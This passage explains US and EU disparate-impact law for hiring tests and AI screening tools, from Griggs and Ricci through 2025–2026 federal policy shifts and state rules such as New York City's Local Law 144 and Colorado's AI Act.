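Suppose an employer's test passes 600 people from A and 400 from B. The employer can usually keep using it if they can show that it predicts job performance. But the employer could still lose a discrimination case if they rejected a work-sample exercise that predicted performance equally well and passed 560 people from A and 480 from B.

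In 1989 the Supreme Court made the second step easier for employers. They only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and workers then had to persuade a court that the reason was inadequate. In 1991 Congress put the burden of persuasion back on employers.

### A rebuttable form of "we're all equal"?

One can read these steps as a rebuttable version of "we're all equal" (WAE). The court first treats the gap as suspect, as if the groups were equally able, and then lets the employer try to prove otherwise. This order of proof resembles the earlier argument that anyone who wants to turn away more of one group should have to show that the difference is real.

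The assumption that all groups are equal (WAE) fits less well with what the employer has to prove. The employer must connect the practice to the job, and evidence that the groups differ in ability is not enough. Suppose 600 people in A and 400 in B are qualified, and the employer uses a height requirement that passes the same numbers but is unrelated to the work. WAE is false, and the gap in selections equals the gap in qualifications, but the employer would still lose. This second step is closer to a test of "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG), because it concerns whether the record measures something relevant. The match is only rough, since a test can predict performance fairly well overall while underrating one group.

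Equal selection rates don't protect an employer either. In Connecticut v. Teal, a 1982 case, 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let Black employees who had failed the exam challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals. Under the Guidelines, agencies usually take no action if the whole process has no adverse impact, but this "bottom line" policy isn't a defence in court.

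The law also rejects WAE as a general policy for correcting injustice. If worse schools have left fewer people in B able to do a job, an employer with an accurate test may keep using it unless there is a suitable alternative. Under Title VII, employers also need not give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in their workforce. The presumption is therefore narrower than WAE. It requires an employer to have a good reason for a practice that excludes one group more than another.

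### Throwing out a test because of its results

An employer who sees a low ratio may want to discard the test before anyone sues. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, did this with its promotion exams. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates, a ratio of 0.54. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued the city.

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters, holding that the city had intentionally discriminated by rejecting the results because of the race of those who did well. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratio didn't meet that standard, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative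 with less adverse impact. The Court found no strong evidence of either.

In *Ricci*, the Court did allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A developer might rely on this to compare several equally accurate models before anyone applies and pick the one with the smallest parity gap. The Justice Department now takes a stricter view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. *Ricci* doesn't settle which view applies to choosing a model.

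### Why separate thresholds may be unlawful

The 1991 amendments also banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban on race-norming, mentioned earlier, rules out separate cutoffs for groups A and B when the groups are defined by one of these characteristics. It would also rule out Feldman and colleagues' method of repairing scores if an employer used it on a hiring test.

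The ban has no exception for accurate corrections. An employer who can prove that a test scores every member of group B three points too low still can't add the points back, because that would alter the results on the basis of group membership. The employer has to find a better test instead.

A parity penalty during training is harder to classify because the finished model can apply one formula and one cutoff to everyone. An applicant could still sue under another part of Title VII, which makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in an employment practice. Colleges face similar limits. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

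### The federal position at the end of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. He described disparate-impact liability as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" and made it federal policy to eliminate its use as far as possible. He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and to review pending cases and existing court orders that relied on it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replied in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstood the law.

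Agencies acted on the order. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Only agencies could enforce those rules, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under them. According to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints. The EEOC also voted to rescind its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records.

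On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its Guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. The Office would allow disparate-impact liability only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it set three conditions. The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must identify an alternative that works equally well, taking cost into account. The employer should win the second step if its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose.

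The last condition would change most cases. The Guidelines call for employers to validate tests that have an adverse impact, and the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether a test predicts job performance. The Office argues that courts should instead presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related. In Friedler and coauthors' terms, this would replace a mild presumption against the records with a strong presumption in their favour.

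The opinion argues reasonably that the Guidelines are burdensome, and that an employer might find it cheaper to balance its numbers than to validate a test. Its account of the second step is harder to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related. Griggs is also a difficulty for the opinion, because the lower courts in that case had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect.

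The opinion did not change Title VII or end private lawsuits, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. A rejected applicant can still sue an employer for disparate impact, and the judge does not have to accept the department's reading. A 2015 Supreme Court decision also allows private suits over housing, although the Court warned against basing liability on a statistical disparity alone.

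The EEOC is moving to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission is going to the White House for review. Other agencies could still apply the Guidelines after the EEOC rescinds them, and the Labor Department's copy was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Rescission would not change the statute either, because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

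In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* called this ironic, because employers also use the data to defend themselves. But the reports can't replace records of who applied, because nobody can calculate a selection rate from the makeup of a workforce alone. The Guidelines call for employers to keep records of how their tests affect each group.

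### Do these rules produce false outputs?

The administration also has an objection specific to AI. In a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump argued that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

Whether the results would be false depends on the records. If the records missed qualified people in group B, the false results come from a program that copies those records. Epstein Becker Green reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, has made the related point that the AI tools employers use can contain "inherent biases". The health-care algorithm described earlier is a clear example, because selecting more Black patients brought its results closer to patients' real needs.

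The objection also conflates predictions with decisions. A bank can leave its estimates of default risk unchanged and approve more loans. That may be unwise, but it doesn't make the estimates false. A disparate-impact rule doesn't require equal results from a company that can justify its practice. The objection is stronger as a worry about incentives. Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors treat a ratio of 0.8 as a hard limit, so some may distort accurate scores to reach it.

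### State and city rules

States and cities can keep their own rules, but Executive Order 14281 directed the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override them.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the rule that comes closest to measuring statistical parity directly. An employer who uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio", its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit.

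For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large disparities. In the earlier example, the two groups' selection rates match at a cutoff of 50 but not at 80. The median is 50, so the impact ratio is 1 even if the employer interviews only people scoring above 80.

Illinois goes further than requiring disclosure. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

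Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law is narrower, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), and companies must comply from January 1, 2027. California's privacy rules on automated decisions start to apply on the same day.

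Colorado was still working on detailed rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply, or for staged deadlines for duties such as meaningful human review. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. Human review can catch some individual mistakes, but a reviewer who sees one application at a time cannot notice a gap between groups.

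### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. It applies when a seemingly neutral rule would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. "Necessary" is a stricter standard than the rational business purpose that the Office of Legal Counsel proposes for American employers.

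European law has no four-fifths rule. In the Seymour-Smith case of 1999, the Court of Justice considered a British requirement that workers have two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77 percent of men and 69 percent of women met it, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said this gap did not appear considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time.

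European law permits limited preferences for an underrepresented group. In the Abrahamsson case of 2000, the European Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required a university to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better qualified candidate of the other sex. An employer who closed the gap in the running example by selecting 200 women ahead of better qualified men would face the same objection.

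Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined European case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap must be to be illegal, so a programmer can't write a single test for this into a system. They proposed that companies instead report a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave judges to interpret it.

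The statistic compares a group's share of rejected people with its share of accepted people. In the running example, group B makes up 60 percent of those rejected and 40 percent of those accepted, a difference of 20 percentage points. An analyst then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, much as in conditional statistical parity.

In the earlier example of conditional parity, 800 people in A and 400 in B had relevant experience, and the employer treated equally experienced applicants alike. Group B then makes up a third of the experienced people accepted and a third of those rejected. Among the inexperienced, it makes up three quarters of both. The disparity disappears once the analyst accounts for experience. A judge who thinks the job requires experience could accept the difference in experience as a justification, while one who learns that employers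 had kept members of B out of jobs where they could gain it might give more weight to the original 20-point gap.
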